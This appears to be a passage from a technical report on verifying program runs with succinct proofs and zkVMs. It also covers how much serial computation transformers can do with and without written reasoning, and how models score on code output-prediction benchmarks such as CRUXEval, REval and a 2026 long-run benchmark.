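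For a run of t steps, the prover needs about t^(1+ε) time to write the proof, where ε is a positive number chosen in advance. With ε = 0.1 and a trillion steps, writing the proof takes about 16 times as long as the run, ignoring constant factors. For a given ε, the checker's time is a fixed power of log t, and that power grows as ε shrinks. Babai and colleagues suggested that one reliable personal computer could monitor a group of unreliable supercomputers in this way.

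The input needs an error-correcting code too. Otherwise the prover could write a valid proof for a slightly different input, and a checker that reads only a few places would probably miss the change.

Sampling works only if the proof can't change after the questions start. A prover that makes up each entry on request could fit its answers to the earlier questions. Babai and colleagues suggest running a separate copy of the prover and asking it one of the same questions, chosen at random, to see whether the answers match. Joe Kilian's 1992 method needs only one prover. The prover builds a Merkle tree over the proof, sends the root, and then reveals only the entries the checker asks for, with the hashes that connect them to the root. If the proof has 2^40 entries, each answer needs 40 hashes, so 100 answers take about 128 kilobytes with 32-byte hashes.

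Kilian's guarantee covers only provers that can't find hash collisions. Silvio Micali's *Computationally Sound Proofs* then removed the need for a conversation between prover and checker. The prover calculates the checker's random questions by hashing its own proof, so any change to the proof also changes the questions. This produces a short certificate that anyone can check later. Micali's argument assumes the hash function is perfectly random, and Goldwasser and colleagues consider it highly questionable that any real function can fully take that role.

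### The cost of proving a real run

Current systems called zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs) use these ideas to prove that a compiled program ran correctly. The prover has to prove every step of the trace, so the work grows with the number of processor cycles, as *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains. "Zero-knowledge" refers to the option to also hide the program's private inputs from the checker.

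*Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) compared two popular zkVMs, RISC Zero and SP1, with ordinary execution on a standard set of benchmark programs, and found that proving was orders of magnitude slower. At a slowdown of 10,000, a test suite that runs for ten seconds would take more than a day to prove. Part of the slowdown comes from the simple processors that zkVMs imitate. These processors have no floating-point instructions, so a program has to carry out each floating-point operation with many simpler instructions.

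That overhead can be worthwhile when many parties need to check one run, as on a blockchain, or when the checker isn't allowed to see the inputs. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) reports that Google used SP1 to support claims about breaking elliptic-curve cryptography with quantum computers without revealing its improved designs.

### A valid proof for the wrong program

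Like a genuine trace, rival provers, sum-checks and succinct proofs confirm only what a program did, not that it meets its specification.

Tan and colleagues point out that a zkVM proof covers the compiled binary, not the source code. If a compiler bug changes what the program does, the zkVM can produce a valid proof of a computation the developer never wrote.

A coding agent could, in principle, attach a proof that its patch passes a project's tests. The grader would not have to install the project or run anything. It would still have to confirm that the proof refers to the right tests and to a binary built from the submitted patch.

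## How much of a run can a transformer work out, with and without written reasoning?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists in a fixed number of layers, typically a few dozen or more. In each layer, attention first updates each token's list using an average of the lists for the tokens so far, with the most weight on those that match best. A small network then recalculates each list separately. Each layer processes all tokens at the same time. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the next token of the text. One pass through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it has the same number of layers whether the program in the text runs for ten steps or a million.

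### One forward pass is a shallow circuit

A model that answers immediately has only one forward pass to work out the run before its answer begins. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a TC0 circuit can reproduce any such pass. They assume that, in a text of n tokens, each token holds at most a constant times log n bits of information, and that the network's basic functions need no more memory than that. If the constant is 2, each token in a 1,000-token text can hold about 20 bits, which is enough to point to another position in the text but not to store the whole text.

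Because the values are short, a shallow circuit can do each local computation. A function of 20 bits has about a million possible inputs, so a circuit can list them all. It uses one AND gate to detect each input, and one OR gate per output bit to combine the AND gates for the inputs that turn that bit on. With NOT gates in front, the circuit has depth three for any function. Comparing two tokens involves 40 bits and so about a trillion AND gates, which is still polynomial in n. Attention must also add up contributions from all n tokens, and TC0 circuits can do that in constant depth. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of layers of gates.

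Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, object that this proof adds the numbers exactly and rounds only at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after each addition. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number after 256 is 258, and 257 rounds to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The usual shallow method for long sums relies on getting the same result however the additions are grouped.

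Li and colleagues also prove the TC0 bound for numbers without an exponent, but leave open the case of floating-point numbers with growing precision. For numbers with a constant number of bits, they prove a tighter bound, AC0, which would prevent a transformer from computing parity on long inputs. Although these assumptions differ, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written reasoning inside TC0.

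If TC0 is smaller than P, no transformer can predict the output of every straight-line program in one pass, because that problem is P-complete. If TC0 is also smaller than NC1, no transformer can do so even for programs that only swap items in a list of five. Both conclusions concern inputs of growing length, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer may easily solve such problems on short inputs.

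### Two layers for each level of a circuit

A transformer can evaluate shallow circuits that it reads as text. Merrill and Sabharwal chose weights by hand so that a transformer with 2d layers evaluates any circuit of depth d made of threshold gates, which test whether at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1. AND, OR and NOT are all threshold gates. A two-input AND, for example, tests whether at least two of its inputs are 1.

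The text lists the gates in order, and each gate has tokens that point to its inputs. Two transformer layers evaluate one level of the circuit. In the first, each pointer token retrieves the value it points to. In the second, each gate averages the values from its pointers and compares the average with its threshold. In the carry circuit from earlier, g2 is a AND b. If a is 1 and b is 0, the average is a half, below the threshold of 1, so g2 is 0.

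The carry circuit has a depth of 5, so it takes 10 layers. A circuit with a million gates and the same depth would also take 10, because the model evaluates all the gates at one level in parallel. A model with 60 layers could evaluate circuits 30 gates deep by this method, but a deeper circuit would need more layers or a shortcut.

A layer in a real transformer can do more than evaluate one level of gates. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, in one pass of Google's Gemma 3 models. At the maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 for the smallest model they examined and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the larger bound. A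 model probably can't follow anything like 11,662 program steps in a pass, because these are only upper bounds and much of the chain consists of sums over thousands of numbers, where each sum takes a dozen or so rounds of addition.

The depth of a pass has also changed little as models have improved. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that depth, by a similar measure, closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has grown slowly in recent years. The paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

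### State-space models have the same limit

State-space models are an alternative to transformers that update a stored state with each token. Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, also stay within TC0, even though updating a state seems better suited to following a program.

S4 and Mamba both multiply the old state by a matrix and add something that depends on the new token. S4 uses the same matrix every time, so 1,000 updates require only the thousandth power of one matrix. Mamba's matrix can change with each token, but it is diagonal, so it multiplies each stored number by its own factor, and 1,000 updates require only products of ordinary numbers. TC0 circuits can compute both the powers and the products.

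A full matrix that depends on the token can represent any rearrangement of five items. Merrill and colleagues show that a one-layer model with such matrices can track a sequence of swaps, a problem outside TC0 if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

### Written reasoning adds serial steps

When a model writes text, each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. A result that took all the layers to compute goes back in at the first layer, so the model can use it in further calculations. T tokens of written reasoning therefore give about T forward passes in sequence.

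Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a constant number of layers and about T reasoning tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. In their construction, the transformer writes the value of one gate per token. Each position encoding records the type of the next gate and the two places its inputs come from. Attention fetches those two values, and the layer's feedforward network applies the gate. For a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the reasoning for the carry circuit is 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, which is a complete execution trace.

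The number of tokens in this construction depends on the number of gates in the circuit, not on its depth. A circuit with a million gates and a depth of 20 takes a million tokens, though a 40-layer transformer with Merrill and Sabharwal's weights could evaluate it in one pass. Li and colleagues also show that if the list of numbers at each token can grow polynomially with the length of the text, each reasoning token can carry out the computation of a whole TC0 circuit.

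Because the position codes store the circuit, a different circuit needs a different model. The theorem still covers straight-line programs given as text, because evaluating them is a problem in P and so has polynomial-size circuits. One model could then handle all such programs of a given length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal with the related result that transformers with polynomially many reasoning steps solve exactly the problems in P.

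Very short reasoning adds little to what a transformer can compute. If a model writes ten tokens that can each be 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible versions of its reasoning. A circuit can test all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written at that point. In general, if the number of tokens is proportional to log n, there are only polynomially many versions to test, so the model stays in the same class of shallow circuits.

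The tokens also have to record intermediate results. Li and colleagues use this to explain why, in an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered directly.

### What small models learned

Li and colleagues tested their theory by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks:

- adding numbers modulo 7 or modulo 2
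- combining rearrangements of five objects
- squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime below 1,000
- finding the output of a random circuit

The transformers had different numbers of layers but the same width of 512 numbers per token. Training took up to a million steps, each with 64 newly generated examples.

In the circuit task, the input described each gate with four tokens: its type, the numbers of the two gates feeding it, and its own number. Some models learned to give only the final answer, while others learned to first write each gate's type, two input values and result. For an AND gate with two true inputs, they would write AND, TRUE, TRUE, TRUE.

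Models that write reasoning also get more information during training, which could explain any advantage they have. Li and colleagues therefore trained a third group to predict the same intermediate values without feeding them back as input. These models had the extra information but no extra serial steps.

On circuits, rearrangements and repeated squaring, the models that wrote their reasoning did better than both other groups, by a large margin when they had few layers. On rearrangements, the models without written reasoning mostly scored around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five objects. With written reasoning, a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. A model that wrote its reasoning got credit only if every token of it was right. Without written reasoning, modular addition, which TC0 circuits can do, was much easier than the other tasks.

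This is good evidence that feeding results back helps small models trained on one task, but weaker evidence about how hard the tasks are. With a prime below 1,000, repeated squaring has fewer than 1,000 possible states, so the table method described earlier gives a shortcut. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't meet the conditions under which cryptographers expect the problem to be serial. Random circuits can also be shallow, because if each gate takes its inputs at random from all earlier gates, the depth typically grows only logarithmically with the number of gates.

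The theorems show what a transformer with suitable weights could do, but training may not find those weights. Merrill and colleagues compared two tasks with 60 possible states each. The first was to track rearrangements of five objects. The second, easier task combined rearrangements of four objects with counting modulo 5, and TC0 circuits can do it. On both tasks, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy on longer inputs. For the second task, either these networks can't represent a solution with a fixed number of layers, or training has trouble finding one. A one-layer recurrent network with nonlinear updates and a one-layer model with full token-dependent matrices learned both tasks at every length tested.

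### Blank tokens and repeated layers

Written reasoning is slow because a transformer generates its tokens one at a time. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies two ways to give a transformer more computation while keeping most of it parallel.

Padding adds blank tokens to the end of the input. The transformer processes them all in the same pass, so they allow more parallel computation but don't add depth. For example, to check a condition on every pair of positions in a 1,000-token text, a transformer can use a million blank tokens, one for each pair. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers with polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. Previously, researchers knew only that padded transformers couldn't solve problems outside TC0.

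Looping runs the same block of layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that log n repetitions help with finite automata and with deciding whether two points in a network are connected. A looped transformer could therefore track 1,000 swaps in about ten repetitions, up to a constant factor, which is similar to the number of rounds needed when merging tables in pairs. With both padding and a polylogarithmic number of repetitions, transformers solve exactly the problems in NC.

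Unless NC equals P, even these transformers can't evaluate every circuit. Repeating a block once for each level of the circuit would avoid this limit, but a deep circuit would then need about as many serial steps as written reasoning does.

Text-diffusion models, which revise a block of text over several rounds, also repeat their layers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 operations for the longest chain in one such model if all the rounds count as one computation. The bound for the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, is 21,235. If the drafts between rounds count as readable text, the diffusion model's bound for the longest chain between two readable points falls to 23,571, slightly more than the ordinary model's.

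### The cost of a long simulation

If a model writes 30 tokens for each iteration of a loop, it needs 30,000 tokens to simulate 1,000 iterations. A model with 27 billion parameters does roughly 54 billion arithmetic operations per token, so the simulation takes about 1.6 quadrillion operations. A processor could run the same number of iterations of a loop like `f`, with a small modulus, in around ten thousand instructions.

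Thirty tokens would be far too few for `f` with a 300-digit modulus. Squaring a 300-digit number by the school method takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications, so 1,000 iterations would take 90 million.

Errors also accumulate. If each step is right with probability p and the errors are independent, all T steps are right with probability p^T:

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
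|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete about 37% of 1,000-step runs without an error. To complete 99% of them correctly, it could make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

Real errors are probably not independent. A model may be reliable on most programs but weak on a particular operation, such as multiplying long numbers. Suppose it makes no errors on 90% of programs and gets 1% of steps wrong on the rest. Its average accuracy per step is 99.9%, but it gets 90% of 1,000-step runs right, instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. The table can also be too optimistic, because accuracy per step may fall as the reasoning gets longer and the model has to find a variable's latest value among thousands of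 old ones.

A model may correct some of its mistakes. If it corrected nine out of ten, its effective accuracy would rise from 99.9% to 99.99% per step, and about 90% of 1,000-step runs would have no uncorrected errors. Some uncorrected errors don't change the output.

The calculation doesn't apply when the model uses a shortcut, such as the formula for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. The model's chance of error then depends on only a few operations, no matter how long the loop is.

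## What do output-prediction benchmarks ask, and how do models score?

In an output-prediction benchmark, a model reads programs with their inputs and has to state each output without running anything. The correct outputs come from running every program beforehand, so a script can mark the answers. The score is usually the percentage of answers that are right on the first attempt.

### Short functions in CRUXEval

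Most of these benchmarks follow *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), which has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input. Here is one of them, with the function renamed:

```python
def trim(string):
    string_x = string.rstrip("a")
    string = string_x.rstrip("e")
    return string
```

The model has to say what `trim("xxxxaaee")` returns. The first line calls `rstrip("a")`, which removes every "a" from the right-hand end of a text. This text ends in "e", so nothing changes. The second line removes both e's, leaving "xxxxaa". GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, answered "xxxx", which the function would return if the two lines were swapped.

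Gu and colleagues used Code Llama 34B, a 2023 model from Meta, to write 102,000 functions. Each time, they gave the model the name of one of 69 built-in Python operations on strings, lists and dictionaries, and asked for a function that used it, with five test inputs. They wanted items that a good programmer could work out in about a minute without taking notes, so they discarded functions that were longer than 300 characters, used floating-point numbers, needed more than trivial arithmetic or ran for over two seconds. They then drew 800 at random from the rest.

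GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The best open model got 44% answering directly. A model's score would typically change by about 1.5 points with a different sample of 800 functions, so a one-point gap between two models usually means little.

Even when it wrote out its reasoning, GPT-4 failed 54 of the 800 output items in all ten attempts. One of these functions returns "Half Life" for numbers between 0 and 1,000 and "Not found" for all others, but GPT-4 kept answering "Half Life" for 6173. Another function removes its argument `s` from the start of its argument `prefix`. GPT-4 instead removed `prefix` from the start of `s`, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the variable name misled it.

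Models that were better at writing code were not always better at predicting what it does. WizardCoder 34B and Phind 34B, versions of Code Llama trained further on code-writing examples, scored over 20 points higher than Code Llama on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions from descriptions. They did not do significantly better on CRUXEval.

### The same functions in other languages

*CRUXEVAL-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the benchmark to 19 languages, including Python. The researchers had language models translate each function, ran the translations against translated tests, and gave the models the error messages so they could fix the code. They then scored models on 500 functions that had a working version in every language.

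GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, correctly predicted 75.4% of the Python outputs. Its scores in the other languages ranged from 70.8% in Racket to 77.6% in JavaScript. Language mattered more for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 57.2% in Python but 43.2% in C++. Two small models trained only on Python could still predict some outputs in languages supposedly absent from their training data, probably because short functions look similar in many languages.

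### Contest programs, and questions with no program

The execution task in *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) has 479 items, based on code that people wrote for 85 contest problems on LeetCode. Jain and colleagues left out programs with many nested loops, complicated arithmetic or long runs. When the models wrote out their reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo scored more than twice as high as a 33-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

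All the programs in this task are correct solutions, so a model that recognizes the contest problem could predict the output by solving the problem itself instead of following the code. A grader of untested code can't rely on this, because the code may not solve the problem.

LiveCodeBench also has a test-output task, which is easy to confuse with the execution task. Here the model gets a problem statement and an input, but no program, and has to say what a correct program would return. Suppose the problem asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, the input is [5, 5, 3], and someone has submitted this line:

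`return sorted(xs)[-2]`

The line sorts the list and returns the second number from the end, which is 5. That is the right answer to an execution question about the submitted line, but the right answer to a test-output question is 3, the output the problem requires.

In the test-output task, a model can also write its own program and run it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DUET* with GPT-4-Turbo on 442 items. The model scored 65.8% by answering directly and 69.4% by running its own code. Their own method scored 81.1%. It takes a vote between the results of running ten generated programs and ten predictions the model makes by following pseudocode, an informal description of the steps.

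Han and colleagues also split a smaller set of items by whether the generated code was correct. When the code was correct, running it always gave the right answer, while following the pseudocode did so 86.7% of the time. When the code had failed at least one test, running it gave the right answer 39.4% of the time. Scores on this task therefore depend on understanding the request as well as on following a computation. GPT-4o's score of 73.5% on the same 442 items isn't comparable with its scores on CRUXEVAL-X.

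### Questions about the steps of a run

A model can predict an output correctly and still be wrong about how the program got there. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, therefore built REval, which asks four kinds of question about a run. It has 3,152 problems based on Python programs from two code-writing benchmarks. The table shows what the four questions would look like for the `trim` example, along with the accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo and the average of all 15 models in the study:

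| Question | Answer for `trim("xxxxaaee")` | GPT-4-Turbo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the line with `rstrip("e")` run? | yes | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| What are the value and type of `string_x` after its line has run? | "xxxxaaee", a string | 71.4% | 35.6% |
| Which line runs after the one with `rstrip("a")`? | the one with `rstrip("e")` | 57.7% | 19.4% |
| What does the function return? | "xxxxaa" | 82.6% | 61.8% |

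The first question has only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The average model could predict most outputs but rarely the next line.

REval also scores how well a model's four answers fit together. An item earns full marks if all four answers are right, half marks if only the output is wrong, and less if only the first two answers or only the first is right. It earns nothing if a right answer follows a wrong one, such as a correct output after a wrong variable value. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.5 out of 100, and the average was 10.3. However, the models answered each question separately, so a model that made an error about one line may not have made the same error when predicting the output.

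The prompt also affects scores. *CodeMind* (2024) compared the same models' output predictions under its own prompt and REval's, using programs found in both benchmarks. Every model did better with the CodeMind prompt, which includes instructions and a worked example. Score differences between benchmarks may therefore come partly from their prompts.

Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that benchmarks like these test models on only one input per program, which gives a narrow view of whether a model understands the code. Their benchmark, DexBench, has 445 pairs of questions, 298 of them about CRUXEval functions. The first question in each pair asks which lines run on a given input, and the second asks for a change to the input that makes the program reach a branch it had skipped. Models that did well on one question often failed when they had to get both right.

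Hasanov and colleagues also warn that models may have seen fixed inputs and outputs in training. LiveCodeBench, which records when each contest problem came out, provides some evidence of such contamination. The scores of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model fell sharply on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, just before the model's release. The execution task shows the same drop.

### Scores for 2026 models

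The scores above come from models released in 2024 or earlier. For newer models, the most informative source is the October 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which supplied the earlier example of checkpoints in a loop. (Its first author is Xiaohong Chen, while REval's is Junkai Chen.)

The benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. Of these cases, 318 use solutions to hard LiveCodeBench problems, 22 use solutions to difficult problems from another contest collection, and 30 use textbook algorithms. The last 30 cases run a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, on 30 different inputs. Each case has four tasks:

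- predict the final output on an input that gives a short run
- predict the final output on an input that gives a longer run of the same code
- give the values of certain variables at a set point inside a loop during the longer run
- give the values of the same variables just after that loop ends

For the two tasks about variables, Chen and colleagues added a few lines to each program to print the values and stop the run. They ran all the programs to get the right answers and to confirm that the added lines didn't change the normal output.

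They tested four models: GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B from Chinese developers. They ran GLM-5.3 only with high reasoning. They ran the other three with high reasoning and again with reasoning off (or at its minimum, for GPT-5.6 Sol), making seven settings in total. Each task began in a new session, with no tools, search or code execution. The time limit was an hour with high reasoning and half an hour otherwise.

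| Model and reasoning setting | Short run | Long run | State inside loop | State after loop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% | 63.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
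| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

These percentages leave out the 49 of 11,200 requests that got no response. Of these, 47 were for GPT-5.6 Sol at the minimal setting, and counting those as wrong lowers its overall score to 24.5%.

Few of the errors come from breaking the required answer format. About 1,200 responses broke it, but Chen and colleagues still accepted 276 of them as correct. The other 955 make up about 14% of all wrong answers.

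### The NetworkX routine and the ceiling on short runs

The NetworkX cases were far harder than the rest. The routine is a version of the network simplex algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of the 120 tasks right, none of them about the values of variables. The other six settings got none right. Answers had to match the correct one byte for byte, and ignoring extra spaces and line breaks at the ends would have added five correct answers across all the settings. Chen and colleagues point out that one routine can't represent library code in general, but these results show that the best models can still fail almost completely on a real program.

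The NetworkX cases also obscure the best models' near-perfect scores on short runs of contest programs and textbook algorithms. With high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol got 372 of the 400 short runs right. At most 6 of those were NetworkX cases, so it got at least 366 of the other 370 right, or about 99%. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 366 of the same 370.

The best models probably score close to the maximum on CRUXEval too, although this is an inference rather than a measured result. CRUXEval's functions are much shorter than most of these contest programs, and Gu and colleagues deliberately excluded heavy computation. On other programs, the four reasoning models that Abdollahi and colleagues tested in 2025 correctly predicted 85% to 98% of outputs, depending on the programs and inputs. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes CRUXEval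 as a clean test of the basic ability to follow execution. It can test that ability in smaller models even if it no longer distinguishes between the best ones.

CRUXEVAL-X and LiveCodeBench's execution task may be near their ceilings because both consist of short or filtered programs. It is harder to guess whether REval is too, because the older models did worse on its questions about variables and the next line than on its output questions.

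Models can still improve on longer runs and on questions about variables. Excluding the NetworkX cases, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning scores about 83% on long runs, 71% on the state inside the loop and 69% on the state after it.

### The effect of written reasoning

Older models didn't always benefit from writing out their reasoning. On CRUXEval's output task, doing so raised GPT-4's score by 18 points but didn't help Code Llama 13B. On REval, it raised a 7B Code Llama model's accuracy at predicting the next line from 10.8% to 21.4%, but lowered its accuracy at predicting outputs from 62.6% to 55.8%. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the model's reasoning about the whole program led it to wrong answers.

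The difference is much larger for the 2026 models. Raising reasoning from off or minimal to high increased the overall score by 33 points for Qwen3.8-27B, 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gain was especially large for the state inside a loop, where DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 1 right answer out of 400 to 211.

This fits the theory that written reasoning gives a transformer the serial steps that a single forward pass lacks. The prompt asked for the answer alone, so a model with reasoning off had little room to write down intermediate values. But the experiment doesn't test the theory directly. A "high" setting can mean different things at different companies, and Chen and colleagues didn't know how many tokens each model used or whether some models hit an output limit before finishing.

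GPT-5.6 Sol got 46% of the short runs right at the minimal setting, so many of them don't need much written reasoning. Some of these programs may have shortcuts, or outputs that are easy to guess.

### What a longer run changes

The short and long tasks use the same code, so Chen and colleagues could compare each model's two answers for each program. In 2,397 such pairs from the Python programs, models were right only on the shorter input in 528 and only on the longer input in 147, a net loss of about 16 points with the longer input. Resampling the programs to estimate the uncertainty gave a loss of about 12 to 20 points.

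With high reasoning, 339 of the 1,372 pairs went from right on the short run to wrong on the longer one, and only 26 went from wrong to right. In the other 1,025 pairs, 189 went from right to wrong and 121 from wrong to right. With little or no reasoning, the models were often wrong even on the short run, so fewer right answers could become wrong on the longer one.

Length may not be the only cause of the loss. A longer input can make the program take different branches, produce larger numbers, require harder arithmetic or lead to a longer answer. Chen and colleagues didn't run a version in which only the number of loop iterations changed, and their analysis of what predicts errors doesn't isolate the effect of length either.

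They also gave GPT-5.6 Sol a hint for each of 12 difficult programs with long runs. Each hint was a correct rule about how the loop behaves, such as a formula linking one iteration to the next, but didn't include the answer. With three attempts per program, the model got 24 of 36 answers right without the hint and 26 with it. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, it got 24 right either way. In some explanations, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake, lost track of a value or copied something wrongly. Knowing a useful rule therefore wasn't enough to reliably get the right answer, though 12 programs are too few to measure a small benefit.

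### Why intermediate values may be harder

In all four high-reasoning settings, models predicted the variables less accurately than the final output of the same long run. This may be partly because they have to get more values right. In the earlier loop example, the final output is one total, but the state after the loop is that total plus two other variables, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

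The values inside a loop also depend on how the particular program works. Every correct solution to a contest problem produces the same final output, so a model can predict that output with any method that solves the problem. Such a method may not give the program's intermediate values, because two correct solutions may store different values partway through. Similarly, the final solution in Gaussian elimination has a shortcut, but the pivots probably don't. Chen and colleagues note that accuracy alone can't show whether a model simulated the program, found a formula or recognized a familiar algorithm.

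The scores may also shift if someone repeats the test, because Chen and colleagues kept only one response per task. The selection favours code with explicit loops and leaves out some programs that are recursive or use a lot of memory. Many of the contest programs were already public, and nobody has measured how many the models saw in training. The custom inputs make it harder for a model to recall a memorized output, but it could still recognize the problem and remember how to solve it.

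## How much serial computation do benchmark programs contain?

P-completeness concerns inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply to a fixed set of questions. CRUXEval has 800 questions, and a table with 800 entries would answer all of them in a constant number of layers, even if each question were an enormous circuit. A perfect score therefore wouldn't refute the theory. Models also fail on programs that need hardly any serial computation, so a poor score wouldn't confirm it.

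Whether a benchmark tests serial computation depends on its programs. Each input value in a run has depth 0, and each later value has a depth one greater than the deepest value that went into it, including values that decided a branch. The run's dependency depth is the greatest depth of any value in it.

### Three short functions

In the earlier example `trim("xxxxaaee")`, the second `rstrip` needs the result of the first, so the chain is two calls long. Each call compares characters from the right until one doesn't match, which takes one comparison in the first call and three in the second. A circuit can use fewer serial steps by comparing all the characters with the letter being stripped at once, then keeping each character that has a different letter at or after its position.

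The "Half Life" function, which GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts, only compares its input with fixed numbers, so all the comparisons can happen at the same time.

Gu and colleagues give another function that GPT-4 got wrong. This version is written differently but does the same thing:

```python
def extend(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    for back in range(n - 1, 0, -1):
        xs.append(xs[-back])
    return xs
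```

For `extend([2, 6, 1, 3, 1])`, `back` runs from 4 down to 1, and `xs[-back]` is the value `back` places from the end of the list. Each `append` moves the end, so the loop adds 6, 3, 6 and 6. GPT-4 added 6, 1, 3 and 1, as if the end had not moved.

In the finished list, the last value is a copy of the second-last, which is a copy of the fourth-last, which is a copy of the eighth-last, an original 6, so the chain has three copies. The distance doubles with each copy, so a list of 1,000 items has a chain of only ten copies, although the loop runs 999 times. Each `append` also depends on the list's current length, but that length follows directly from the iteration number.

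GPT-4's errors on these three functions can't have come from long chains. Three functions can't represent all 800, but the filters make deep computations unlikely. Gu and colleagues kept an integer operation only if one of its numbers was 3 or less, and a string or list operation only if one of its arguments had length 3 or less. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes the filters as also removing functions with many execution steps, but the only such limit Gu and colleagues list is two seconds of running time, enough for tens of millions of simple Python operations.

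### A loop with 1,002 iterations and a shallow solution

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues has much longer runs. One of its programs, abc310_e, is the loop with `zeros`, `ones` and `total` from the discussion of checkpoints. It counts the substrings of a string of 0s and 1s that give 1 when their characters are combined from left to right with NAND. For the short input, 00110, it runs five iterations and prints 9. For the long input, "01" repeated 501 times, it runs 1,002 iterations and prints 251,502.

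If z, o and t are the old values of `zeros`, `ones` and `total`, the loop updates them like this:

| Character | New z | New o | New t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | z + o | t + z + o |
| 1 | o | z + 1 | t + z + 1 |

Each new value is a sum of old values and constants, so the updates are linear. The `if` in the loop doesn't change this, because it tests the input character and not the state. A 4-by-4 matrix acting on the column (1, z, o, t) can represent each update:

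```
character 0      character 1
1 0 0 0          1 0 0 0
1 0 0 0          0 0 1 0
0 1 1 0          1 1 0 0
0 1 1 1          1 1 0 1
```

The whole run is a product of 1,002 of these matrices, and multiplying neighbours in pairs takes ten rounds. Each round needs one multiplication step and two addition steps, so the longest chain has about 30 arithmetic operations. This method works for any text of the same length.

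For "01" repeated k times, there is also a formula. In each pair, the 0 adds z + o to the total and sets z to 1, so the 1 then adds 2. The sum z + o always equals the number of characters read so far, which is 2(j − 1) before pair j. Pair j therefore adds 2j, and the total after k pairs is:

2 + 4 + … + 2k = k(k + 1)

With k = 501, this is 501 × 502 = 251,502. The formula also gives the checkpoint after 501 iterations, which consist of 250 pairs and one more 0. The pairs give 250 × 251 = 62,750, and the last 0 adds 500, for a total of 63,250.

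The problem needs even less depth than the matrix approach uses. NAND with 0 always gives 1, and NAND with 1 flips the previous result. The result for a stretch therefore depends only on where its last 0 is, or on its length if it has none. A circuit can process every position in the text at once, finding the most recent 0 and calculating how many stretches ending at that position give 1. TC0 circuits can add up these counts in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers is enough for texts of any length.

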